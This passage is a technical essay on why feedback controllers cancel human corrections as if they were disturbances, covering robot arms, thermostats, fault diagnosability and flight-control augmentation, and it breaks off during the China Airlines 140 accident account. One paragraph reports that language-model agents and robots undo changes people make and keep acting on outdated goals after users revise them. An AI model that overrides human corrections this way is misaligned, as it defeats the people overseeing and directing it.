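# When a Feedback Loop Cannot Tell a Human Correction from an Environmental Disturbance

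## A feedback loop and the signals that enter it

A feedback loop measures how far a system is from a target and acts to close the gap. Thermostats, autopilots and robot arms all work this way, and people nearby sometimes want them to do something else. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table, on a planned path that runs too high above the table. Someone sitting beside the arm pushes it lower, and it follows the hand down. When the person lets go, the arm climbs back to its old path, and the person has to push again.

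The push was a correction: a deliberate human input that aims to change what the system is doing. The arm handled it as a disturbance, which is an input from the environment that moves the system away from its target and that the loop exists to counteract. Nothing in the arm is broken. Its controller imitates a spring and a damper stretched between the actual position and the planned one. Engineers call this impedance control, and it is the most common scheme for robots that people touch. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write the force for motion along a single line as

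force = k(x_d − x) + b(v_d − v)

where x_d and v_d are the planned position and speed, x and v are the actual ones, k is the stiffness and b the damping. A hand that presses steadily with force f shifts the arm by f/k, so 10 newtons against a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre buys 5 centimetres. Take the hand away and the spring pulls until the 5 centimetres are gone. The person can change where the arm is, as Losey and O'Malley point out, but not where it is trying to be. Ten people who worked with such an arm in the study by Losey and colleagues gave it 1.70 on a seven-point scale for understanding how they wanted the task done, against 5.10 for a version that learned from their pushes.

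### The parts of the loop

The plant is the system being controlled, such as the arm, a car, or a heated room. The controller is the rule that determines how to act on the plant. The reference, r, is the target value or plan. Subtracting the measured output from the reference gives the error, e, and the controller turns the error into a control signal, u.

In a block diagram, the loop is a ring with a few junctions. The reference enters at the first junction, which subtracts the sensor's reading from it. The controller, C, turns this error into u. A second junction adds any outside force that acts on the plant's input, and the total drives the plant, P. At the plant's output, a third junction adds anything that shifts the output directly. The result is y, the quantity people care about. A sensor reads y, perhaps with some offset or noise n, and the reading returns to the first junction.

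A person can therefore act on the loop at four points: the reference, the plant's input, the plant's output and the sensor. The environment usually acts only at the last three. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives the slope of a road as an example of a load disturbance, an outside influence that adds to the engine's effect.

The loop gain, L = PC, governs how the loop responds to all of these inputs. It is the combined response of the controller and plant over one trip around the loop. If L is 9, an error of one unit produces nine units of output. L depends on frequency, which is how quickly the signal oscillates. At each frequency, L is a complex number because the loop can delay a signal as well as change its size.

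### What survives of each input

Write d_i for a push on the plant's input and d_o for a direct shift of its output. The ring then amounts to two equations:

y = P(u + d_i) + d_o

u = C(r − y − n)

Put the second into the first and collect the terms in y:

(1 + L)y = L r + P d_i + d_o − L n

Now divide by 1 + L. Two fractions do all the work from here on, the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) and the complementary sensitivity T = L/(1 + L). Their numerators add up to 1 + L, so S + T = 1. The output is

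y = T r + P S d_i + S d_o − T n

Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, derives the same relation, with one general term for disturbances in place of the two here.

A correction that arrives as a new reference passes through T. When L is 9, T is 0.9, so nine tenths of the requested change appears at the output. The same correction made as a direct shift of the output passes through S, and one tenth of it remains. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) note in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* that S is the response from the reference to the error and also from an output disturbance to the output. The fraction by which a loop falls short of a new reference is therefore also the fraction of a direct shift that remains after feedback. A designer who strengthens the loop so that it follows its reference more closely also makes it cancel more of any correction a person makes by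 shifting the output directly.

A push on the plant's input affects the output through P S, just as a hill does. The hand on the robot arm is an example. In the model of Losey and colleagues, the arm's joints respond only to the sum of the torques from the motors and the person.

A change to the sensor reading passes through T, so it affects the output as strongly as an equal change to the reference, but with the opposite sign. If the sensor reads too high, the loop lowers the output.

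A loop's response to a signal entering by one of these routes can be a poor guide to its response to a signal entering by another. In an example from Åström, the plant is 1/(s − 1), whose output runs away without control, and the controller is (s − 1)/s. (The variable s lets engineers handle responses over time as ordinary algebra.) Multiplying the two cancels the factor s − 1, which leaves L = 1/s and a smooth response to a new reference. But the response to a push on the plant's input still has s − 1 in its denominator, so it grows without limit, and a test that only changed the reference would miss this.

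L varies with frequency by design. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* describes the usual compromise. At low frequencies, a large L brings S close to zero and T close to one, which gives good tracking and good rejection of disturbances. At high frequencies, a small L brings S close to one and T close to zero, which limits the harm from sensor noise and model errors but lets most of a fast disturbance through.

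### A worked example

In a very simple plant, the output y is the control signal u plus an outside input v, so y = u + v. At each step, the controller adds half of the current error to u. The reference is 20, and the loop starts at rest with u = 20 and v = 0.

In a room on a freezing day, let u be the number of degrees that the heating supplies. Someone finds 20 degrees too cold and wants 24. They could carry in a fan heater that adds 4 degrees, so that v = 4, or turn the thermostat's dial to 24. They could also make the thermostat's sensor read 4 degrees too high, but that would be a mistake.

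| Step | Output with a steady push of +4 | Output with a reference of 24 | Output with a sensor reading 4 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 21 | 23 | 17 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 23.75 | 16.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 24 | 16 |

The fan heater raises the room to 24, so the error is −4. The controller reduces the heating by 2, then 1, then 0.5, and the room cools. The size of the error halves at each step, from 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, because if r and v stay constant, the next error is r − (u + e/2) − v, which is e/2. The fan heater is still running at full power when the room is back at 20. Sunshine through a window would have produced the same numbers if it had added the same 4 degrees.

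Turning the dial produces errors of the same sizes, 4, 2, 1, and 0.5, but now they measure how much the room still has to warm. The room reaches 24 and stays there. The false sensor reading lowers the room to 16, so a person who could reach only the sensor would have to cool it to make the room warmer.

Because this plant passes u through unchanged, a signal added to its input has the same effect as the same signal added to its output. In general, the two effects differ by the factor P.

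By the time the fan heater is switched off, u has fallen to 16, so the room drops to 16 at once, then recovers through 18, 19 and 19.5. The person wanted 24 but got 20, followed by a spell of cold.

### Why the corrections that last are the ones that vanish

The controller in the example keeps a running total of past errors, and this is integral action. The common industrial form adds a second term that responds to the present error alone:

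u = k_p e + k_i ∫ e dt

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, prove that if a loop with integral action settles, with u and e both constant, the error e must be zero. If e were any other constant, the integral would keep growing and u would keep changing with it, which contradicts the assumption that u had settled. The proof also holds for plants that are nonlinear or change over time, as long as the loop has an equilibrium.

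A steady push therefore cannot still affect the output once the system is at rest, because any remaining effect would be a steady non-zero error, which integral action rules out. Without the integral, some of the effect would remain. Åström and Murray give an example with only the proportional term, in which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 after a unit change of reference. Since S governs both the error after a reference change and the effect of a shift at the output, the same fractions of a steady output shift would remain.

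The loop responds differently to a push that changes over time. If a push of +4 is applied to the worked example for only one step, the output reads 24, 18, 19, 19.5. The full push appears in the output, followed by an error half as large in the opposite direction. If the push instead grows by 1 at every step, the error settles at −2, because half of −2 less another 1 is −2 again, and the output stays at 22. A person can therefore hold the output two units above its reference for as long as they keep pushing harder. They can also hold it there with a constant push if the actuator runs out of range. If u could not go below 18, a push of +4 would leave the output at 22.

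Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Integral action*, explain the steady case in terms of S. Integral action makes S zero at zero frequency, so the output reaches any constant reference and the loop cancels any constant disturbance at the output. The loop cancels a constant disturbance at the plant's input only if the integrator is in the controller. The robot arm's mass integrates the force on it, which gives the loop a kind of integral action, but the spring-and-damper controller has no integrator. A steady hand therefore holds the arm 5 centimetres off its path for as long as it presses. With an integral term in the controller, the arm would push back against the hand until it regained its path. When the hand let go, the arm would overshoot to the other side, as the room did.

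Integral action is close to universal in industry. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, 97% of which used the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) algorithm. They note that early controllers had only a proportional term plus a constant, called the reset value, which an operator adjusted by hand until the steady error went away. Integral action, first called automatic reset, automated this adjustment. If an operator now adds a constant to u by hand, this changes the plant's input, and the integrator cancels the change.

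Software that watches a task and replans has much the same structure as the worked example, with a stated goal as the reference and a revised plan as the control signal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) models agents built on language models as discrete-time closed loops. Even if the code contains no integrator, a loop that issues new steps whenever the state differs from the goal can settle only at the goal, so it will undo a change that a person makes to the state without changing the goal. Robotics researchers tend to count this as a success. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts human interventions and lighting changes in the same robustness test, as disturbances that a household robot should overcome. In the experiments of *PRTS* (2026), which presents a robot-control model of that name, people waited until a robot had finished assembling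 three gears and then moved one back to where it had started. The robot picked it up and fitted it again. An older model, π0.5, often treated the job as still finished, which counted as a failure. That judgment is reasonable, since the instruction had not changed and the people were simulating accidents, but the cameras could not have distinguished this from someone removing a gear because it was the wrong one. The remedy in the worked example was to change the reference, but even that is unreliable with language-model agents. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), web-browsing agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions after the user had revised the request.

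## When a correction and a disturbance cannot be told apart

Neither a better camera nor a better program would have helped the robot that refitted the gear. This follows from a general result that can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose a controller chooses each action from everything it has measured so far. The system runs twice from the same starting state, once with a correction and once with a disturbance. Suppose also that the two runs give the same measurements for as long as the controller takes the same actions. The first measurement is the same in both runs, so the first action is too. The second measurement is then the same, so the second action is too, and this repeats for as long as the system runs. The controller therefore responds to the correction exactly as it responds to the disturbance. If it acts partly at random, the same proof works when both runs use the same random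 numbers.

The proof does not depend on how the controller works. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives equally general bounds on a robot's performance. These bounds depend on the robot's sensors and task, and hold even for a neural network with billions of parameters, however it was trained.

In the room from the worked example, suppose that a fan heater and the sun would each add 4 degrees. People want 24 degrees when they have switched the heater on, and 20 when the sun is shining in. The thermostat has only a thermometer, so it brings the room to the same temperature, T, in both cases. It misses by |24 − T| with the heater and |20 − T| with the sun. These misses add up to at least 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. Settling at 22 makes the larger miss as small as possible. If heaters account for a quarter of such cases, settling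 at 21 gives the smallest average squared miss. Acting at random does not solve the problem. A controller that passes these inputs with probability q wrongly cancels a correction with probability 1 − q and wrongly passes a disturbance with probability q, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) proves a lower bound on the average cost of any feedback controller, given how much its sensors reveal about the state of the system. The bound falls as the sensors reveal more, and if they reveal nothing, it equals the cost of the best plan fixed in advance. The thermostat has no information about the source of the 4 degrees, so its designer could have chosen between 21 and 22 before anyone installed it.

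Trained people face the same limit. Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* that the otolith organs of the inner ear measure the sum of gravity and acceleration, so they cannot separate a tilt of the head from a change of speed. When an aircraft accelerates forward at a quarter of the strength of gravity, the combined force swings back by about 14 degrees, much as if the nose had risen by that angle. A pilot without a visible horizon may respond by pushing the nose down, which can increase the acceleration and strengthen the illusion. In one simulator study that Carriot and colleagues cite, pilots flew better with practice but still failed to recognise what was happening to them.

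### What is left after subtracting the loop's own effect

A controller's actions also affect its measurements, but it has a record of those actions. In a linear system,

y = G_u u + G_h h + G_d d

where y is now the list of all the measurements, h is the correction and d is the disturbance. Each G describes how strongly an input shows up in each sensor at each frequency. Subtracting G_u u leaves the residual, which is the part of the measurements that the controller's own actions do not explain:

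z = G_h h + G_d d

In *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Varga (2019) uses the same model with a fault in place of the correction. Most of the theory below comes from work on faults, because a fault, like a correction, is an unknown input that engineers want to distinguish from disturbances.

For the room, the residual is y − u, which equals the outside input v. It stays at 4 while the fan heater runs, even after the room has cooled to 20. Integral action removes the correction from the output but leaves it in the residual, so a controller that tracks its own actions can still detect that something is adding 4 degrees, though it cannot identify the source.

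Since u has dropped out of z, the controller in a linear system gains nothing by experimenting. It subtracts the effect of whatever it does and is left with the same sum. In other systems, the controller's choice of action can help tell explanations apart. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) measures how well each control input would separate one possible fault from the others. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) calls a set of explanations "fundamentally limited" for a given sequence of actions if at least one other explanation predicts the same measurements as the true one. A different sequence might separate them. For example, an arm could give way slightly, expecting a guiding hand to follow it and a jammed drawer to stay put.

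### The rank conditions

Suppose first that the disturbance can be any signal, and that G_h and G_d are columns of constants with one row per sensor. If G_h is c times G_d, then a disturbance of size ch produces the same readings as a correction of size h, so the indistinguishability result applies. If G_h is not a multiple of G_d, some weighted sum of the readings cancels every disturbance but still responds to corrections.

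Rank, the number of independent columns in a matrix, turns this into a test. A controller can detect the correction, whatever the disturbance does, if and only if

rank [G_d G_h] > rank G_d

Varga gives this condition for systems that change over time, where the entries of each matrix depend on frequency, and for any number of disturbances. To pick out each of m corrections, even when several occur at once, the requirement rises to

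rank [G_d G_h] = rank G_d + m

In most systems, whether a feedback loop can tell a correction from a disturbance depends on how many of each there are and how many measurements the loop has. It needs more measurements than disturbances to detect a correction, and at least as many measurements as corrections and disturbances combined to separate all the corrections. A single sensor can do neither if one unrestricted disturbance reaches it.

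*Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) proves a lemma that shows why such tests work. If two explanations fit the same readings, their difference produces readings of zero. The correction is therefore unique exactly when no disturbance can cancel a non-zero correction at every sensor.

Recovering the size of a correction over time is harder than detecting it. Varga shows that a stable filter can do this exactly only if a stable calculation can undo the correction's effect on the sensors. Varga (2017) gives a related warning in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* about faults that persist but show up only in a brief transient. Suppose that the one sensor free of disturbances measures speed. If a hand moves an arm and then holds it in place, the sensor registers the hand only during the movement. The controller could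 add up the speeds to work out where the hand had taken the arm, but any small bias in the sensor would add up too.

A neighbouring line of work asks how to estimate the state of a plant while unknown inputs push it around. Engineers call an estimator that can do this an unknown-input observer, and Hautus's paper *Strong detectability and observers* (1983) laid much of the groundwork. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + E d_k with readings y_k = C x_k, *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Unknown-Input Observers* (2024) states the exact conditions:

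rank(CE) = rank(E) = q

rank [zI − A, −E; C, 0] = n + q for every complex number z with |z| ≥ 1

Here n is the number of state variables, q is the number of unknown inputs, and the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Under the first condition, every unknown input affects the sensor readings one step later, and no combination of these inputs cancels out in those readings. The second condition rules out any hidden motion that persists or grows while all the readings stay at zero.

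Darouach gives an example of a hidden motion that dies away. The system has three state variables, two sensors and one unknown input. If all three variables start at a and the unknown input is ae^(−t), all three follow ae^(−t) while both sensors read zero. An observer cannot determine the state immediately, but its estimate can still converge to the true state because the hidden motion fades.

*Structural Invertibility and Optimal Sensor Node Placement for Error and Input Reconstruction* (2019) points out that being able to estimate a system's state does not guarantee being able to recover its input, or the reverse, unless the initial state is known. An observer that treats a person's push and the wind as a single disturbance can track an arm very well and still give no estimate of the push. The broader problem in Di Loreto and Ébérard's *On the existence of strong functional observer* (2025)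 is useful for corrections because the quantity to estimate can include the inputs as well as the state.

### Two sensors

Suppose that a fan heater adds h degrees to the room and the sun adds d. After the controller subtracts its own heating, one thermometer gives

z₁ = h + d

A reading of 4 is consistent with h = 4 and d = 0, with h = 0 and d = 4, or with h = 104 and d = −100. Both columns are the number 1, so adding G_h does not raise the rank.

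If a meter on the heater's plug gives a reading that is converted to degrees, then z₂ = h. The correction is z₂, and the disturbance d is z₁ − z₂. The rank is 2, so the controller can let through whatever the heater adds while cancelling the sun's effect.

Replace the meter with a second thermometer, farther from the window, which feels the heater just as strongly but only nine tenths of the sun:

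z₂ = h + 0.9d

The rank is still 2. Ten times the second reading minus nine times the first is 10h + 9d − 9h − 9d, which is h. But the same weights apply to the thermometers' errors. If these are random and independent, with the same typical size in each thermometer, the error in the result is typically √(10² + 9²) = √181 ≈ 13.45 times as large. Thermometers that are usually right to within 0.1 degrees therefore give an estimate of h that is usually right only to within about 1.3 degrees.

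Averaging reduces random errors, provided that the heater stays on, but it takes 181 pairs of readings to match the precision of a single reading from the meter. Averaging does not reduce an error in the model. If the second thermometer picks up 0.92 of the sun's warming instead of the assumed 0.90, the formula returns h + 0.2d however many readings go into it, so 4 degrees of warming from the sun add 0.8 degrees to the estimate of the heater's effect.

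### How distinguishable two causes are

Rank gives the same answer for the meter and the second thermometer, so engineers need something finer. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, p and q:

K(p‖q) = average of log(p/q), taken over readings that come from p

If p is the distribution of readings under a correction and q is the distribution under a disturbance, K is the average evidence one reading gives for a correction over a disturbance when there is a correction. K is zero when the two distributions are the same. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means λ apart, then K = ½(λ/σ)².

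The size of the disturbance is usually unknown, so the correction should be compared with the disturbance that imitates it best. Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk do this in *Quantitative Stochastic Fault Diagnosability Analysis*, where they define the distinguishability of one fault from another as the smallest K over all sizes of the other fault. For a correction of size 1 and sensor errors with standard deviation 1, their formula gives 0 for the single thermometer, 1/2 with the meter and 1/362 with the second thermometer. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes a total K of log 20, or about 3, summed over the readings. If the correction stays constant, this takes about 6 readings with the meter and about 1,080 with the second thermometer.

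The score for telling a correction from a disturbance grows with the square of the signal. With sensor errors of 0.1, a 4-degree correction scores about 4.4 even with the second thermometer, which gives odds of about 80 to 1 from one pair of readings. A second thermometer that seems useless for small corrections can therefore work well for large ones, as long as the ratio of 0.9 is right.

Eriksson and colleagues also prove that no linear test for separating the two causes can exceed the value calculated for the model. In their example with four faults, the best of three simple residuals reached 1.33 for detecting one of the faults, compared with the model's limit of 2.0. An engineer can use the measure to find out whether a better test exists or whether only a better sensor would help. Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander (2013) later applied it to a heavy-duty diesel engine.

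A series of readings can contain information that no single reading does. Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk, in *Quantitative Fault Diagnosability Performance of Linear Dynamic Descriptor Models*, study an electric motor with two possible faults: an unwanted voltage at its input and an offset in its speed sensor. The distinguishability of a constant voltage fault from a sensor offset that may vary freely is zero over two samples and 0.0403 over five. The distinguishability of a constant offset from a voltage fault that may vary freely rises from 0.0384 to 0.5794, so the constant offset is much easier to identify. Distinguishability also depends on how the fault changes over time. With the same total energy over five samples, a constant voltage fault scored 0.0242, a ramp 0.0176 and a late step 0.0119.

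Kullback-Leibler divergence is awkward to use because it becomes infinite if a correction can produce readings that no disturbance could. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. The paper applies this distance to whole trajectories, since two faults may overlap at any one moment and still develop differently.

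### What the controller has to know beforehand

The rank conditions allow for any disturbance, but real disturbances are more limited, and so are the corrections people make. Suppose two allowed pairs of correction and disturbance produce the same total, h₁ + d₁ = h₂ + d₂, where each symbol now means an entire history of readings. Then h₁ − h₂ = d₂ − d₁. The controller can therefore recover the correction if and only if no nonzero difference between two allowed corrections equals a difference between two allowed disturbances. Every method of separating the two works by restricting which corrections or disturbances are allowed.

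Separate channels distinguish corrections from disturbances by making them produce different patterns across the sensors, as with the meter on the plug. This works only if the designer knows that the disturbance misses one sensor or reaches the sensors in a fixed ratio. Even a perfect force sensor on a robot's handle detects only that the handle was pushed, so a deliberate push and an accidental bump can produce the same reading.

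Timing helps a controller tell corrections from disturbances if corrections come at known moments or last longer. Using duration delays the controller's response, because it has to wait to see how long a signal lasts. Frequency helps if the two occupy different bands, so that a filter can keep one and discard the other. Where the bands overlap, a linear filter treats both signals alike.

The brain uses all three on the signal from the otoliths. It combines that signal with those from the eyes and from the semicircular canals, which detect rotation. It also tends to attribute long-lasting signals to tilt and short ones to acceleration, according to *Gravity as a Strong Prior*. *Learning capabilities to resolve tilt-translation ambiguity in goldfish* cites earlier experiments in which people in the dark perceived side-to-side motion as motion when it was faster than 4 cycles per second, but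 as tilt when it was slower than one cycle every 20 seconds.

A correction and a disturbance can also be told apart by size, even when they use the same sensor, start at the same moment and occupy the same frequencies. Suppose a person can add heat only in steps of 4 degrees, and the sun never changes the temperature by as much as 2. A single thermometer is then enough, because rounding the residual to the nearest multiple of 4 always gives the correction. A residual of 5.3 must be a correction of 4 and a disturbance of 1.3. A linear loop cannot use this difference in size, because doubling its input doubles its response, so it passes the same fraction of a large signal as of a small one. Rounding is nonlinear, and so is a threshold that ignores small inputs.

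A correction and a disturbance can also be told apart by their waveforms. Suppose the correction is a constant h and the disturbance grows steadily from zero by b per second. The readings after one and two seconds are then h + b and h + 2b. Twice the first reading minus the second gives h, with √5 ≈ 2.2 times the random error of a single reading. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) builds estimators on this kind of knowledge, using small models that generate a step or a ramp. The method depends on how the signal changes over time, not on when it starts or how long it lasts, though one could call it a form of timing.

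Waveform can help even when nobody knows how the signals combine at the sensors. Independent component analysis, reviewed in *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013), separates mixed signals using only their statistics. It requires statistically independent sources, none with a bell-curve distribution, and, in the standard version, as many sensors as sources. It fails with bell-curve signals because many different mixtures then fit the data equally well. It also returns the sources in no particular order, so identifying the person's signal requires other information.

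A controller can also tell inputs apart by assuming that only a few act at once. Suppose one input affects only the first sensor, a second affects only the second sensor, and a third affects both equally. If only one input acts at a time, a reading of (4, 0), (0, 4) or (4, 4) identifies it. If two can act together, (4, 4) could also come from the first two. *Invertibility of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Sparse Inputs* (2024) gives the exact conditions for identifying inputs in systems that evolve over time. When at most s inputs are active, its test for recovering the initial state involves sets of 2s inputs, because two explanations with s inputs each can differ in up to 2s inputs.

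| What differs | What the designer assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The disturbance reaches the sensors in a known ratio | The ratio is 0.92 instead of 0.9 |
| Timing | Disturbances are short | A gust that lasts as long as a deliberate push |
| Frequency | The two signals occupy separate bands | A slow, sustained acceleration in a jet |
| Size | The sun adds less than 2 degrees | Sunshine that adds 3, which rounds to a correction of 4 |
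| Waveform | The disturbance grows steadily | Drift that levels off and looks constant |

A controller may give no sign that one of these assumptions has failed. When there is nothing to look at, the brain interprets a sustained signal from the otoliths as tilt. This is usually right, because sustained horizontal acceleration without visual cues is rare in nature. In an accelerating jet, however, the canals' response fades after the first moments while the otoliths keep signalling, and the pilot gets a convincing but false sense of climbing, as Carriot and colleagues describe.

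## Separating corrections by channel

A thermostat's dial is a channel that only people use. Sunshine warms the room but never turns the dial, so the controller does not have to infer the source of a change in the reference temperature.

In the basic loop, this convenience has a catch. If a correction h and a disturbance d both shift the output directly, what remains of them is

S h + S d

and no choice of S keeps a larger share of h than of d. If the person moves h to the reference, the output changes by

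(1 − S) h + S d

A small S now passes most of h and cancels most of d, but a single controller still determines both responses. At frequencies where the magnitude of the loop gain is close to 1, the magnitude of T often rises above 1, which makes the output overshoot whenever someone turns the dial. Changing the controller to fix the overshoot would also change how the loop handles disturbances.

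### A filter for commands alone

The way out is to put a filter, F, between the person and the loop, so that the controller computes

u = C(F r − y − n)

The output then becomes

y = T F r + P S d_i + S d_o − T n

Only the first term has changed. F is outside the loop, so it appears in neither S nor T, and a stable F cannot make the loop unstable. If T is 1.5 at some frequency, setting F to 2/3 there brings the response to the dial back to 1 and leaves the response to a draught unchanged. Engineers call this a two-degree-of-freedom structure because the designer chooses both C and F. *An H approach to two degree of freedom design* uses this structure for a distillation column. The feedback controller provides stability and disturbance rejection, the filter shapes the response to commands over time, and a single calculation produces both.

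Another version sends the command straight to the plant as well. Let M be the response that the designer wants people to get, and P₀ the designer's model of the plant:

u = C(M r − y − n) + (M/P₀) r

The second term is feedforward, which acts at once instead of waiting for an error to appear. The first term moves the loop's target along with it. Substituting u into y = P(u + d_i) + d_o and collecting terms gives

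y = M r [1 + S(P/P₀ − 1)] + P S d_i + S d_o − T n

If the model is right, the bracket equals 1. People get M, disturbances get S, and the designer can choose the two separately.

In the room from the worked example, P is 1, so the feedforward term adds 4 degrees of heating when someone turns the dial from 20 to 24. A designer who prefers a gentler change can let M rise by one degree per step. Neither choice changes how the loop responds to the fan heater.

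| Step | Dial at 24, basic loop | Dial at 24, with feedforward | Dial at 24, one degree per step | Fan heater of +4, in all three designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| 1 | 22 | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 21 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 24 | 24 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 23.75 | 24 | 24 | 20.25 |

Both terms are necessary. If the extra 4 degrees went to the heating while the loop's target stayed at 20, the output would follow the last column, and the loop would cancel the person's request as it would cancel heat from sunshine.

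The bracket in the formula also shows the effect of a poor model. Suppose the heating is 20% stronger than the designer thought. The feedforward term then warms the room by 4.8 degrees instead of 4, and the loop removes the extra 0.8 degrees over the next few steps. Faanes and Skogestad (2003) show that, without feedback, an ideal feedforward controller leaves a fraction of the original error equal to the model's relative error, so feedforward helps only if the relative error is below 1. If the heating were 2.5 times as strong as expected, the room would overshoot by 6 degrees, more than the 4-degree gap feedforward was meant to close.

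### What the filter cannot change

F and M do not change the waterbed effect, in which lowering S at some frequencies raises it at others. The plant also limits F and M themselves.

The simplest constraint on M is delay. If heat takes two minutes to reach the thermometer, M must include those two minutes, unless people ask for changes in advance.

Some plants begin by moving the wrong way. In the algebra of s, such a plant has a zero at a positive number z, meaning that P(z) = 0. Starting from rest, its output then satisfies

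∫ y(t) e^(−zt) dt = 0

for any input that does not itself grow too fast. The weight e^(−zt) is always positive, so an output that moves at all must at some time be positive and at some time negative. The textbook chapter *Aircraft Dynamics and Classical Control Design* gives an example from a model of the F-16 fighter at low speed. Deflecting the rudder rolls the aircraft one way directly, but it also makes the aircraft sideslip, and the sideslip rolls it back. The response of roll rate to rudder has a zero at 2.177, so no rudder movement, by a pilot or a computer, can roll this model in one direction only. A filter that tried to cancel the zero would contain 1/(s − 2.177), and its output would grow without limit. The weight in the integral halves every 0.32 seconds, so a brief roll the wrong way at the start has to balance a much larger one later. Asking for a faster response makes the wrong-way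 roll bigger.

Commands and disturbances also stop being separable when the actuator that responds to both reaches its limit. If the heating can supply at most 22 degrees, a dial set to 24 gets 22, and a draught that takes away 2 degrees leaves the room at 20. Aircraft that use one pair of surfaces for both pitch and roll have a version of this problem. McRuer and Johnston (1975) note in *Flight Control Systems Properties and Problems* that a partial pitch command and a partial roll command can add up to drive one surface to its limit while the other still works.

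All of this helps only with commands that arrive at the reference input r. When a person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the designer has to measure the push to give that correction its own channel.

### Dampers and command augmentation

A yaw damper stops an aircraft's nose from swinging left and right. It measures the yaw rate, how fast the nose is turning, and moves the rudder to oppose it. In a steady turn the nose also keeps turning, so the damper opposes that too. According to *Aircraft Dynamics and Classical Control Design*, pilots had to press the pedals harder than normal to make a coordinated turn, and they objected strongly.

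A one-line model shows why. Let p be the pedal input, ω the yaw rate, g a gust's effect on the yaw rate, G the rudder's effect on it, and K the strength of the damper. The rudder moves by p − Kω, so

ω = (G p + g)/(1 + GK)

If GK is 3, the damper cuts both the effect of a gust and the pilot's turn to a quarter, so the pilot needs four times as much pedal to get the original turn. The textbook's remedy is a filter that lets the feedback signal fade during a steady turn, which separates the gust from the turn by frequency.

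Command augmentation separates them by channel. It reads the pilot's controls, works out what motion they ask for, and feeds back only the difference between that and the measured motion. The rudder then moves by p + K(G₀p − ω), where G₀ is the designer's estimate of G, and

ω = G p (1 + G₀K)/(1 + GK) + g/(1 + GK)

With an accurate estimate, the pilot gets the full turn and the loop still reduces the gust's effect to a quarter. If the estimate is half the true size, the pilot gets (1 + 1.5)/4, or about 63%, of the turn. This is the feedforward structure again, with the pedal's direct link to the rudder as the feedforward path.

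Designers have used the idea widely. *F-15 Flight Control System*, a page for flight-simulator pilots, describes a damper that compensates for gusts and a second function that measures stick and pedal inputs. The Apache helicopter's pitch channel uses rate, attitude and the pilot's stick position, according to the army manual *TM 1-1520-238-T-7*.

How the pilot's command is measured matters more than the formula suggests. McRuer and Johnston compare measuring the force on the stick, the stretch of the spring that gives it its feel, and its position. Many aircraft of their time had two paths from stick to tail, one mechanical and one electrical. With a force sensor, the electrical path needed a threshold so that friction in the mechanism would not register as a command. If the threshold was too high, a small push on the stick moved the tail mechanically while the electrical command stayed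 at zero. The augmentation system then opposed the resulting motion, as a damper would, because it received no matching command. McRuer and Johnston warn that this could effectively reverse control for small movements.

They also describe automatic trim, which slowly moves the control surfaces to take over a steady load. In one arrangement, it switches off when the pilot deflects the stick. If the pilot uses the manual trim button without moving the stick, the automatic trim stays on and cancels the manual trim.

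### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs what followed almost second by second.

The tail of an A300 has a horizontal stabiliser that can tilt as a whole, with elevators hinged to it. The control column moves the elevators, and trim moves the stabiliser. The stabiliser, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting it by one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators by one degree.

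At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which calls for a go-around, in which the aircraft adds thrust and climbs away from the runway. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. The first officer pushed the column forward to get back down to the approach path. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, though the commission could not establish which pilot did so. The autopilots engaged in the active go-around mode, so their reference was a climb while the first officer was still pushing for a descent.

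| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser (negative raises the nose) | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | −5.3° | 0 to 1° nose-down |
| 11:14:18 | Both autopilots engage | −5.3° | 3.5° nose-down |
| about 11:14:36 | Stabiliser nears its nose-up limit | −12.3° | 8.5° nose-down |
| 11:14:57 | Automatic protection raises thrust | −12.3° | 9.9° nose-down |
| 11:15:03 | Captain takes over | −12.3° | close to the nose-down limit |

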